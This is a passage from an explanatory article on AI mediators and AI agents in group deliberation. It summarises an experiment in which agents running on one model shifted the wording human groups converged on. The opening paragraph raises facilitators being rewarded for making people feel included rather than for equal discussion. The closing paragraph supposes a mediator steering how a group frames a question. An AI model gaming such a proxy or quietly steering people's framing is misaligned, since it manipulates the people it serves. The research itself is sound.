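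Training these facilitators on participants' preferences would have rewarded them for making people feel included, without making the discussion more equal. Consensus scores wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the facilitators changed what groups chose but not how much they agreed. The Habermas Machine's developers could run a similar check by giving the same questions to groups with different mediators and comparing the policies people end up supporting.

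### AI agents as ordinary members

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* describes an experiment in which AI agents were participants rather than mediators. Over 40 rounds, people and AI agents met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions. The researchers measured how similar everyone's wording was by the end.

With no agents, the average similarity was 0.695. It was 8% higher when one participant in eight was an agent, 23% lower when a third were, and 14.5% lower when half were. When three quarters were agents, similarity rose to 0.725, but the people in those groups were adopting the agents' wording. Human-led groups tended to describe the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares.

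The agents gained influence in two ways. They started with similar descriptions, because they all ran on the same model, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told agents to stick to their own expressions, the groups agreed less but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. A smaller model had much less influence.

Choosing words for a shape is different from forming an opinion about asylum, because people in the game had good reason to copy their partners and their values weren't involved. But the result suggests how a mediator could change how a group talks about a question without being rewarded for it. If a mediator's statements keep describing the voting age as a matter of "maturity", members may start to discuss it in those terms, even if nobody in the group had used the word before.
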